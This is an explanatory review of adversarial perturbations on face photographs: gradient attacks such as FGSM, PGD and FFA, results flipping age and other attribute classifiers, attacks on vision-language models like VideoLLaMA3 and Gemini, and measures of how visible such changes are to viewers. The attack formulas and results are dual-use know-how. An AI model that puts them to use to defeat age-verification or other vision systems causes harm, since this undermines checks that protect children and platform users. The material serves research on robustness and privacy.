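# Adversarial Perturbations on Face Images: How Visible They Are and Whether They Shift Human Judgements of Age and Other Attributes

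## Perturbed faces and the three questions to ask of them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated from a machine-learning model to alter a classifier's output. Two research groups independently published effective methods for calculating such changes in 2013, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Much of the later research on how people respond to perturbed images uses photographs of objects and animals. Faces raise an extra issue because people often judge the same properties that the model predicts, such as how old someone is, whether they are smiling, and whether they look trustworthy. A model that predicts such a property is an attribute classifier, whether it outputs an age in years or chooses between "young" and "not young". Online platforms use attribute classifiers to enforce minimum ages.

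Adding a faint perturbation to a portrait of a twenty-year-old woman can change an attribute classifier's label from "young" to "not young". Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, tried to flip the "Young" label on 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 face images, and succeeded for most of them.

Three questions arise about the woman's portrait. Does the classifier's output change? Can a person tell that someone has altered the picture? Does a person now think she looks older? The second question is about the perturbation's visibility. The third is about a judgement shift, which is a change in what people say about the face itself, in the direction the attacker intended. Rozsa and colleagues measured the classifier's output but did not show the pictures to viewers, so their results are not evidence about visibility or about how old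 anyone looked.

### The picture as numbers

A digital photograph is an array of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. The face images that Rozsa and colleagues used measure 178 by 218 pixels, or 116,412 values each. A perturbation is a second array of the same shape, filled with small positive and negative numbers, which the attacker adds to the first.

Researchers usually cap those numbers. The cap, called the perturbation size and written ε (epsilon), is the most that any one colour value may change. With ε = 2, a red value of 120 can end up between 118 and 122; with ε = 32, between 88 and 152. The cap applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 116,412 of them by the full amount at once. (Other measures of size add up the change over the whole picture.) With a suitable ε, the cap preserves most of what identifies the original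 picture, but people may still notice the change, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance, such as "sixty years old", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The two are equivalent when a label has only two values, because if the correct answer is "young", the only wrong answer is "not young". The distinction is important for research on people, because researchers can't tell whether a perturbation shifted viewers' judgements in the intended direction unless it had one.

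Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. Such an attacker can calculate a perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. It often works there too, which is called transfer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, calculated perturbations for object photographs on ten models together and tested them on two others. The perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of image and the condition.

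A human viewer is a black box in this sense. Nobody can calculate from a person's brain whether to raise or lower each colour value, as an attacker can from a model's internals, so any calculated perturbation that shifts people's judgement does so by transfer from a model.

### How the answers come apart

Drawn-on stubble is a visible change that can mislead a machine. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) digitally added stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick to photographs of children and tested seven age models on them, with a threshold of 13 years. In the worst case, adding stubble made a model classify as at least 13 61% of the children it had correctly placed under 13. Four of the seven models estimated that one six-year-old was at least 13. These overlays are not adversarial perturbations,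 because nobody calculated them from a model. Sarridis and colleagues did not ask viewers how old the children looked, though few adults would mistake a six-year-old with drawn-on stubble for a teenager.

Calculated perturbations can also be visible without changing people's judgement, at least when viewers have enough time. Elsayed and colleagues chose ε = 32 for their object photographs because people could notice the perturbation on the screen but would still name the object correctly given unlimited time. When viewers saw the pictures for only about a fifteenth of a second, they made more mistakes on the perturbed ones than on the clean ones.

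The opposite case, a change that people don't notice but that shifts their judgement, is harder to establish. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two perturbed versions of one object photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. At ε = 2, viewers chose the version with the matching perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people is real but tiny compared with the effect on the network. The result does not show that the perturbation went unnoticed, because viewers were not asked whether the pictures had been altered. The study also did not test faces, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether a perturbation could make a person look more trustworthy.

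Many papers call their perturbations imperceptible without examining whether people can see them. Rozsa and colleagues make imperceptibility part of their definition of an adversarial image, and then accept any picture that scores at least 0.95 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. Elsayed and colleagues reject the requirement. They argue that it would make adversarial images for people impossible by definition, because changing what a person takes an object to be already changes what that person perceives. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) makes the more practical objection, also from object photographs, that visible artefacts appear once an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

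*SCOOTER*, by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence on how often researchers check whether people can see their perturbations. They reviewed work on attacks with no cap on how much they change colour values, such as attacks that recolour part of a scene. Many of the papers did not evaluate image quality, and others relied on automatic measures that predict human perception poorly. Fazlija and colleagues then tested six such attacks on object photographs with 346 people, and none produced imperceptible images. Capped perturbations are usually fainter, so this result is weak evidence about a face at ε = 2, but it shows that untested claims of imperceptibility can be wrong.

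Fazlija and colleagues also define a successful attack in a way that separates the three questions. The model must answer wrongly, people must still give the picture its original label, and their average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a set tolerance of their average for untouched pictures. The definition assumes that every photograph has exactly one correct label, which is reasonable for a photograph of a bus but much less so for the age of a face.

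### True age, perceived age and age labels

The woman in the portrait has a true age, twenty, and a perceived age, which is the age viewers guess. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) used APPA-REAL, a collection of 7,591 face photographs that records both ages, with guesses from about 38 viewers for each photograph. They trained models to predict how widely the guesses for a face spread and obtained a standard deviation of about 4.2 years, which means that roughly two-thirds of guesses would fall within 4.2 years of the average. Viewers also tend to guess too high for young faces and too low for old ones.

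A dataset's age label may be neither of these ages. In AICIP's *UTKFace*, a set of over 20,000 face photographs from the internet, an algorithm estimated each person's age and a human annotator checked the estimate. Sarridis and colleagues, who use the set, describe its labels as exact, which is a stronger claim than the dataset's own page makes. CelebA has only a yes-or-no label for "Young", and its labels have weaknesses too. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), people independently re-annotated the 40 attributes. They agreed with one another at least 95% of the time on only 12 attributes, and on three they agreed no more often than coin tosses would.

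A shift in perceived age should therefore be measured against the perceived age of the original portrait, not against true age or a label. If viewers of the perturbed portrait guess on average that the woman is 23, that is no evidence that the perturbation worked, since they might well have guessed 23 for the original. Small shifts are hard to detect because guesses vary. If the perturbation added one year to perceived age, a study that showed each version to a separate group would need around 280 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

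### Detection tests and forced choice

A detection test measures visibility. Viewers see one picture at a time, some perturbed and some untouched, and say whether each has been altered. The hit rate is the proportion of perturbed pictures that a viewer calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the same proportion for untouched pictures. False alarms do happen. In a study of faces from *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants rated pictures for artefacts from 1 to 5, and 7.4% of their ratings of untouched originals were 4 or 5, the scores for strong artefacts that harm the image.

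A hit rate on its own therefore mixes up two things, how well viewers can see the perturbation and how readily they say "altered". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the standard way to separate them, which is a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. The result is how far apart the viewer perceives perturbed and untouched pictures to be, in units of the viewer's own variability.

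Suppose a viewer calls 93.3% of the perturbed faces altered and 30.9% of the untouched ones. The z values of these rates are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and the viewer sees the perturbation fairly well. A more suspicious viewer who says "altered" to 93.3% of both kinds has the same hit rate but a d′ of zero.

The measure assumes that the viewer's impressions of both kinds of picture follow normal distributions with equal variance. It has no finite value if a viewer detects every perturbed picture or never raises a false alarm, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of pictures of each kind, before calculating the rates.

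In a two-option forced choice, viewers see two pictures together and must pick one. They cannot answer "neither" or "don't know", so guessing gives 50%. The question decides what the test measures: "Which of these has someone altered?" tests visibility, while "Which of these people looks older?" tests for a judgement shift. If viewers have no prior preference for either position, the proportion who choose the favoured picture is

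Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The viewer with a d′ of 2 should pick out the altered face on Φ(1.41), or 92%, of trials.

Suppose that viewers compare two versions of the woman's portrait and choose the perturbed one as older on 520 of 1,000 trials. This is 52%, the same figure that Veerabadran and colleagues obtained with objects, and it corresponds to a d′ of only 0.07. Pure guessing would produce 520 or more about one time in ten, so this result would not establish that the perturbation had an effect. Guessing would very rarely produce 5,200 or more out of 10,000 independent trials, though the effect would be just as small.

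Forced choice is sensitive because the same viewer judges both versions, so a tendency to guess high for everyone cancels out. The drawback is that a viewer may choose the perturbed portrait as older while thinking that both versions look twenty.

A viewer may also choose the perturbed picture because it looks rougher. To guard against this, researchers often compare it with a flipped control, a picture to which they add a mirrored copy of the same perturbation. The mirrored copy is the same size but no longer lines up with the image, and in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment it changed the test models' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Even with this control, Veerabadran and colleagues found that viewers saw more distortion in the pictures with the original perturbation than in those with the mirrored one, so they had to run a further check to show that people were not choosing on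 that basis.

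## How a small perturbation changes an attribute classifier's output

A classifier for the attribute "Young" reduces the 116,412 colour values of the woman's portrait to a single number, its score. In the networks that Rozsa and colleagues trained, a score above zero means "young" and any other score means "not young". Training moves the score towards +1 for faces labelled "young" and towards −1 for the rest. To change the answer with a faint perturbation, an attacker must move the score across zero by changing the colour values only slightly.

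The attacker therefore needs to know how changing each value affects the score. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, calculates the score's rate of change with respect to every value in one backward pass. Raising each value by one level in turn and rerunning the classifier would take 116,412 runs. Together, the rates of change form the gradient, written ∂f/∂x, where f is the score and x is the picture. A negative entry for a red value means that raising this value lowers the score.

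### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies every colour value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b

Its gradient is just the list of weights. Suppose that there are 116,412 values, that every weight is either +0.00001 or −0.00001, and that the portrait's score is +1. Changing one colour value by 2 levels moves the score by only 0.00002. But if the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 2 levels and raises every value that has a negative weight by 2 levels, all the changes push the score the same way:

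116,412 × 2 × 0.00001 ≈ 2.3

The score falls from +1 to about −1.3, and the answer becomes "not young". Changing each value by one level would have been enough, because that lowers the score to −0.16.

If the attacker chooses the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 2 × 0.00001 × √116,412, or 0.007. A calculated perturbation of the same size moves the score about 341 times as far. The gap widens with the size of the picture, because the effect of aligned changes grows with the number of values, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root. Mirroring a perturbation also destroys the match between its signs and the weights, which is why the flipped control works.

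Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the picture changes. The gradient at the original portrait is reliable only for small steps, which is the main reason some attacks recalculate it many times.

### Three ways to calculate the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

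Here J is the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size, so almost every colour value moves by the full ε. This attack is untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker measures the loss against the desired answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Most of the networks that Rozsa and colleagues trained use a squared loss, J = (f(x) − y)², where y is +1 or −1. With this loss, FGSM can push a score in the wrong direction. If the woman's label is +1 and her score is 1.2, raising the score increases the loss, so the attack moves the score further from zero and cannot flip the answer. A softmax loss avoids this problem because it converts separate scores for "young" and "not young" into probabilities and always grows as the correct label becomes less probable. When Rozsa and colleagues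 repeated FGSM in small steps and ignored how much the picture had changed, they flipped 56.6% of correct answers on networks with squared loss and 88.5% on networks with softmax loss. The problem with squared loss probably accounts for only part of the difference, since their own method, which does not have it, also did better on the softmax networks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. In its targeted form, each step is

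x_new = P(x_old − α · sign(∂L/∂x))

where L is the loss measured against the desired answer and α is the step size, for example one level. P stands for projection, which moves any value that has strayed outside the limits back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 2, a red value that started at 120 may climb to 121 and then 122, but if the next step takes it to 123, the projection returns it to 122. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limits. *AdaptaFace* (2026) describes a benign use of this procedure, in a system that perturbs the input frames of a facial-gesture recogniser so that it registers the gesture the user intended. The system runs only a few steps per frame to keep up in real time.

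The third method is specific to yes-or-no attributes. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, introduced the fast flipping attribute method (FFA), which uses the gradient of the score itself:

η = −w · ∂f/∂x

Here η is the perturbation and w sets its strength. Because the formula contains no loss, the attacker does not need to know the correct label. FFA keeps the size of each gradient entry, so it changes the influential colour values most and barely changes many others. To find the smallest sufficient w, the attacker moves along this direction in steps that double each time until the classifier's output flips, then runs a binary search within the last step. In the linear example, the search would find a w of about 85,900, which changes every value by 0.86 of a level. Images store these values as whole numbers, so the change rounds to one level.

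As written, the 2016 formula can only lower a score, so it can turn "young" into "not young" but not the reverse. The 2018 paper by Rozsa and colleagues restates the method using the squared distance between the score and zero. The gradient of half that squared distance is f(x) · ∂f/∂x, and subtracting it moves the score towards zero from either side. The printed equation adds the gradient, which would move the score away from zero, but the text describes movement towards it. The same paper adds an iterative version, which changes no value by more than one level per step and recalculates the gradient each time.

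### Models that output years, age groups or text

Many age models have no yes-or-no score. Sarridis and colleagues divide them into models that predict an age in years and models that assign a face to an age group. For a model that outputs years, the attacker can treat the estimated age as f(x) and step in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂f/∂x)

To push the estimate towards a particular age, such as 60, the attacker uses PGD to minimise (f(x) − 60)². The arithmetic from the linear example also applies here. If every weight were 0.0001 years per level, positive or negative, changing each value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the estimate would add about 23 years. Random changes of the same size would typically move the estimate by less than a month.

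An untargeted attack does not control whether the age estimate rises or falls. If the model estimates that the twenty-year-old woman is 22, increasing the squared error raises the estimate, but if it estimates 18, the same attack lowers it. A study of judgement shifts therefore needs an attack designed to raise the estimate in every case.

A model that estimates age in years has no class boundary to cross, so researchers must define a successful attack, either as a shift of some number of years or as crossing a threshold such as 18. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) applied FGSM, PGD and two other untargeted attacks to a network trained on APPA-REAL faces, with an attack boundary of four years on either side of the original estimate. The paper also proposes a detector, which it reports caught at least 96% of these attacks. It does not report how far the estimates moved on average, so it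 confirms that standard attacks can be applied to age regression but does not show how strong they are.

For a model that assigns age groups, the attacker raises the probability of the chosen group. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, need a different objective because their output is text. Such a model first passes the picture through an image encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model then works from the embedding. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calculates its gradient through the encoder alone, which saves the attacker from working backwards through the much larger language model. In work on faces, Bondurant, Das and colleagues (2026), in *3D FaceShell*, minimise

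L = 1 − cos(E(x′), E(t))

where E is the encoder, t is a generated picture of a face with the desired attributes in the same pose, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the perturbed portrait's embedding comes to resemble that of an old man's face, the language model is likely to describe an old man.

### Forty attributes and a thousand photographs

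In their first experiment, Rozsa and colleagues trained a separate 16-layer network for each of the 40 CelebA attributes. The average error was 9.20%, which was low for 2016. The researchers then tried to flip all 40 classifications for each of 1,000 random training photographs, making 40,000 attempts. FFA succeeded 16,021 times on the networks with squared loss and 23,791 times on otherwise similar networks with softmax loss. Both totals include flips that corrected a wrong classification. With squared loss, 13,268 flips turned a correct classification into a wrong one and 2,753 did the opposite.

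A flip in the classifier's output counted only if the picture stayed close to the original on PASS, an automatic similarity score. The 2016 paper gives this condition as a score below 0.95, which would admit only pictures that had changed a lot. The 2018 paper gives it as 0.95 or above and reports the same totals, so the 2016 version is a misprint that doesn't affect the results.

The 2018 paper also covers the iterative attack and MOON, a single network that predicts all 40 attributes. The table gives the proportion of correct answers that FFA turned into wrong ones while meeting the similarity condition.

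| Classifier | Line search | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, squared loss | 36.6% | 59.7% |
| Separate networks, softmax loss | 57.2% | 78.4% |
| One shared network (MOON), squared loss | 44.0% | 73.8% |

MOON was slightly more accurate than the separate networks, with an error of 9.06%, but its answers were easier to flip. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not reliably indicate robustness. Longer training also did little to improve robustness. Between the second pass through the training data and the end of training, the average error of the separate networks with squared loss fell from 9.78% to 9.20%, while the number of successful FFA flips fell only from 16,539 to 16,021.

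On the separate networks, FFA flipped "Young" and "Big Nose" for most photographs but never flipped "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace". On MOON, the same method flipped almost every attribute, so resistance evidently depended on the network as well as the attribute. The results therefore don't establish that hair and jewellery are inherently harder to flip than age. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety in general, since it shows only that one search along one path found no perturbation that flipped the attribute.

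Rozsa and colleagues found that wrong answers were easier to flip than correct ones. They call a misclassified photograph a natural adversarial image if a small perturbation would correct it. In the training set, this was true of nearly 73% of the wrong answers from the separate networks and about 95% of those from MOON. The most likely explanation is that wrong answers tend to have scores near zero, where a small change is enough to flip them. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with a CelebA label, and many of those labels are unreliable, so some of the corrections may have replaced a reasonable answer with a bad label.

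A single perturbation can even improve a classifier's accuracy across a whole dataset. In *Data Fine-tuning*, Chhabra, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) left the classifier unchanged and calculated one faint pattern to add to every photograph to lower the average loss. On LFW, a collection of about 13,000 face photographs, accuracy rose from 87.94% to 91.17% for gender and from 76.18% to 82.42% for smiling. The gains were smaller on CelebA, where accuracy for "Attractive" rose by only 0.06 percentage points. The larger gains suggest that some errors come from a consistent mismatch between the photographs and the classifier, which the same small shift can offset in many pictures.

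### Whether one attribute drags others along

On the separate networks, a perturbation that flipped one attribute, such as "Young", seldom changed the output for others, such as hair or smile. Rozsa and colleagues describe one exception, in which 26% of the perturbations that flipped "Goatee" also flipped "No Beard", an attribute that overlaps with it in meaning.

On MOON, related attributes flipped together much more often. Perturbations aimed at "Goatee", "Mustache" or "Sideburns" flipped "No Beard" more than 70% of the time, and more than half of those aimed at "Young" also flipped "Attractive". Others, such as "Wearing Hat" and "Pale Skin", did not change when the attack targeted another attribute. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a mechanism that fits this pattern. When two classifiers share most of their layers,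 a perturbation calculated to make one misclassify an image also alters features that the other uses. If the second classifier's output depends on the first one's attribute, that output may flip too. The paper uses this effect deliberately to produce images that cause a model to misclassify a protected attribute such as gender.

A perturbation calculated on a network like MOON to make a woman in a portrait look older may also add features the network associates with being less attractive. If people in an experiment then judge the portrait differently, the researcher has to ask them about both age and attractiveness to find out which judgement shifted.

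### Results on recent models

More recent studies confirm that attribute classifiers are easy to mislead when the attacker has access to the model. In *Invisible-Face*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) study perturbations as a privacy tool to stop companies from extracting attributes from shared photographs. They tested six common network architectures and counted an attack as successful only if the network got gender, age and race all wrong for the same UTKFace photograph. Almost every method, including FGSM and PGD, had a high success rate, although the rate fell by about 20% on VGG-16, the largest of the six networks. In one respect, age was the easiest attribute to attack in this test, because the networks sorted people into 20-year age groups, and a shift of a year or two counted as an error for someone near the edge of a group.

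Their own method, run at ε = 8, could also attack many attributes at once. Even with ten attributes targeted, including "Young", "Eyeglasses" and two hair colours, it made the classifier get all of them wrong on more than 86% of CelebA photographs. This weakens the idea that some attributes are inherently safe from attack, though the ten did not include "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace", the two that had resisted in 2016.

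Success depends much more on access to the model. When Yang and colleagues calculated perturbations on one of the six networks and tested them on the other five, most methods lost more than 60% of their success. FGSM and PGD also did poorly against four commercial face-analysis services, from Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Face++. Yang and colleagues' own method lost only 17.2% on average when transferred between networks. It averages gradients over several attributes and over slightly altered copies of the photograph, so the perturbation depends less on any one network's peculiarities. Even so, its success against the commercial services was only moderate. In *Facial soft-biometrics obfuscation through adversarial attacks*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2024) also found that perturbations could hide gender, age and ethnicity from models the attacker could not access. They tested three defences,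 including adversarial training, which means training on perturbed pictures. All three reduced the effect only partly and made the models considerably less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Vision-language models are vulnerable too. Bondurant and colleagues built three-dimensional models of 100 celebrities' faces, added a thin layer of faint coloured spots near the surface, and asked vision-language models about seven attributes in the resulting pictures. The spots raised VideoLLaMA3's error rate from 19.3% to 66.4%. They raised the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025 whose internals the researchers could not see, from 15.4% to 50.4%. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer questions about faces, and the study did not cover the leading models of late 2026.

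Age was again among the easiest attributes to disturb. VideoLLaMA3 got age wrong on 83.3% of perturbed faces, compared with 64.1% for gender and 49.7% for expression. These figures may overstate the differences in the perturbation's effect, because Bondurant and colleagues do not give separate error rates for the untouched faces, and age may already have been the hardest question. Making the model give a specific age was harder, and the attack succeeded in only 40.8% of cases.

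Random noise raised VideoLLaMA3's error rate only from 19.3% to 22.5%, as the linear example predicts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the noise altered the pictures less than the attack did. It scored 0.09 on LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference on which identical pictures score zero, while the attack scored 0.15. But one of the older attacks in the same comparison scored 0.24 and raised the error rate only to 24.7%, so the amount of change cannot fully explain the difference in error rates.

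If a perturbation works because its pattern lines up with the model, slightly altering the picture should weaken it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) found that perturbations reduced the performance of ordinary vision-language models to almost nothing, and that random transformations of the picture restored it to about the level of models with specially hardened encoders. Malik did not study face attributes in particular. An attacker can prepare for this defence by applying random transformations while calculating the perturbation. Bondurant and colleagues did so with random crops and changes in brightness and contrast. VideoLLaMA3 then gave the attacker's intended answer 45.0% of the time across all viewing angles, compared with 17.6% without this step.

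The strongest attacks on Gemini also changed the pictures a great deal. Two methods that perturb flat images raised Gemini's error rate to 67.3% and 76.0%, compared with 50.4% for the three-dimensional method, but their LPIPS scores were around 0.4. Bondurant and colleagues describe visible noise, colour distortion and warping in pictures from such attacks. These attacks made much coarser changes than the one or two levels per colour value that are enough in the linear example.

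## How large a perturbation on a face can be before people see it

Papers on perturbed faces measure the size of a change in at least six different units, and the same symbol can refer to more than one of them. In one study, ε = 5 allows every colour value to change by up to 5 levels. In another, it limits the total change over the whole picture, which can amount to about 3 levels per value. Results from tests with viewers can be compared only once the sizes are in the same unit.

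### How much the numbers changed

Most attacks use the maximum change for ε because it is the easiest measure to enforce, but it depends only on the largest single change. Altering one red value in the woman's portrait by 2 levels gives a maximum of 2, and so does altering all 116,412 values by 2 levels. Brightening the whole portrait by 2 levels is practically invisible, while a fine pattern of +2 and −2 adds a faint grain, but both have a maximum of 2. A change with a large maximum can also look natural. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* describes protecting photographs from face-swapping software partly by relighting the face. Relighting can change colour values by much more than a typical ε and still produce what looks like an ordinary photograph.

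The Euclidean distance takes every change into account:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the changes to the n colour values. The distance grows with the number of values, so it doubles for the same grain on a picture twice as wide and twice as high. It also depends on the scale on which the software stores colours, which may run from 0 to 255, from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. A Euclidean ε is therefore hard to interpret without the number of values and the colour scale.

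The mean squared error (MSE) removes the dependence on picture size by averaging:

MSE = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), where a higher figure means a smaller change:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

For pictures of the same size, these three measures always rank changes in the same order, so reporting all three gives no more information than reporting one. None of them depends on where in the picture the changes are or whether they form a pattern.

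The table converts between the units for the woman's portrait, assuming that every colour value changes by the full amount.

| Change to every value | MSE | PSNR | Euclidean distance (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 1 | 48 dB | 1.3 |
| 2 levels | 4 | 42 dB | 2.7 |
| 4 levels | 16 | 36 dB | 5.4 |
| 8 levels | 64 | 30 dB | 10.7 |
| 16 levels | 256 | 24 dB | 21.4 |
| 32 levels | 1,024 | 18 dB | 42.8 |

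Each doubling of the change lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. A single FGSM step comes close to these figures because it moves almost every value by the full ε. If the changes were spread evenly between −ε and ε, the MSE would be a third as large and the PSNR 4.8 dB higher. The conversion helps with later comparisons because some experiments that show perturbed faces to people and monkeys set the perturbation size by MSE.

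Converting PSNR to a typical pixel change can also expose mistakes. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) perturb photographs of faces so that an image generator can't learn to imitate the person. They report a PSNR of 59.95 dB for their method at ε = 4. This figure is probably an error, because it would mean a typical change of about a quarter of a level, while the attack moves values by more than one level at each step.

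### How similar the pictures look

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures in small windows, each several pixels wide. For each window, it uses the average brightness of the two versions (μx and μy), how much the brightness varies within each (σx and σy), and how closely the two patterns rise and fall together (σxy):

SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / ((μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂))

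The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the result stable in dark or flat windows. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

Suppose a perturbation adds noise of 8 levels without changing the average brightness. In a window of smooth cheek, where the brightness has a standard deviation of 3 levels, the SSIM with the usual constants is 0.54. In a window of hair with a standard deviation of 30 levels, it is 0.97. With noise of 2 levels, the SSIM is 0.95 for the cheek and 0.998 for the hair. At either noise level, the PSNR would be the same in both windows.

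SSIM penalises noise more on plain surfaces, where it is easier to see, but averaging the score over the whole picture partly hides this. A grainy cheek has little effect on the score if hair and background fill most of the picture. Researchers also often calculate SSIM on a greyscale version of the picture, which removes most changes that affect only hue. Both SSIM and PSNR can drop sharply if the whole portrait moves sideways by one pixel, although nobody would notice the difference.

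PASS, the score Rozsa and colleagues used to decide whether a flipped attribute counted, was designed to handle such movements. It first aligns the perturbed picture with the original, correcting for shifts, rotation and perspective, and then calculates structural similarity (SSIM). The perturbations in their experiments did not move the face, so their PASS cutoff of 0.95 is roughly an SSIM of 0.95. In the example above, noise of 2 levels on a smooth cheek just reaches that cutoff. PASS otherwise has the same weaknesses as SSIM.

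LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network trained to classify images and measures how far apart the outputs of several layers are. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ID-Eraser*, use a version built on a network called VGG. LPIPS can detect a change in texture or shape that barely affects PSNR. Because it relies on a neural network, however, a perturbation may distort its output too. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, warn that a learned measure may rely on features similar to those used by the face-recognition model under attack. They recommend combining it with a measure that has a fixed formula, such as MSE or SSIM.

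These measures can rank pictures differently by how much they have changed. Luo and colleagues compared their protection against face swapping, which redraws the whole face, with four methods that add noise. Their method had the worst PSNR, 32.1 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 6.3 levels, but the best SSIM (0.957) and LPIPS (0.020). The noise method with the best PSNR, 37.5 dB, changed values by about 3.4 levels and scored 0.953 on SSIM and 0.035 on LPIPS. Luo and colleagues say that observers can hardly tell their pictures from the originals, and they support this with example pictures and metrics. The metrics alone can't settle this, because their method would be judged the most visible of the five by PSNR and the least visible by SSIM and LPIPS.

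### Why skin shows noise more than hair does

Fine detail in a picture masks noise of a similar fineness. A few specks are hard to pick out among strands of hair, but on a cheek, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, they may be the only detail. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* reports that the same adversarial texture is more noticeable in smooth areas. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, found that attacks seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin. They based this on the faces where viewers identified the attacks most and least often, and did not control skin area or lighting. Brightness may matter partly because room light reflecting off the screen washes out small differences in the dark parts of a picture.

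Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient are badly suited to faces for this reason. They change a smooth cheek by the full ε even where the change contributes almost nothing to the attack. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, similarly argue that any uniform cap cuts off the most effective changes and still leaves unnecessary noise elsewhere. An attacker can instead adapt the perturbation to the picture's texture. The face-swapping defence described above smooths its gradient over a wide neighbourhood in rough areas and a narrow one in smooth areas, which weakens the visible texture it adds to skin.

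A perturbation of a given ε is therefore probably easier to see on a child's smooth face than on a wrinkled or bearded one, but the tests on faces described below don't compare detection across age groups.

### Distance, screens, comparison and compression

Whether someone can see a fine pattern depends on how large it appears to the eye. People are most sensitive to patterns of roughly three to five light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and can't see patterns finer than about 50 to 60 cycles per degree at any contrast. On a monitor with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, viewed from 60 centimetres, one degree covers about 42 pixels. The finest pattern this screen can show alternates light and dark pixels, so it has about 21 cycles per degree. From twice the distance, it has about 42 and is very hard to see at low contrast. If the viewer stays at 60 centimetres and enlarges the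 portrait fourfold, the pattern has about five cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive.

Phone screens have much smaller pixels. At a pixel size of 0.055 millimetres and a viewing distance of 30 centimetres, alternating pixels produce about 48 cycles per degree, so the finest noise is practically invisible until the viewer zooms in. Real perturbations also contain coarser patterns, which remain visible from further away. Some inexpensive screens can display only 64 steps per colour and imitate the rest by mixing neighbouring steps, so they may not reproduce a change of 1 or 2 levels accurately.

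Viewers also notice changes more easily if they can compare the picture with the original. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that people who see a friend's photograph on social media don't have the original beside it, so weak changes go unnoticed. Side-by-side tests are therefore better suited to an adversary who wants to know whether anyone could find a difference than to a platform that wants to know whether a moderator would suspect an upload. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses both arrangements to study software that hides identity. Participants first see faces one at a time and rate separately how natural each one looks and how visible its defects are. Later they see an altered face next to its original and mark which characteristics still match. Separate ratings are useful because a face can look unnatural without any visible noise, and a genuine old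 photograph can be full of defects.

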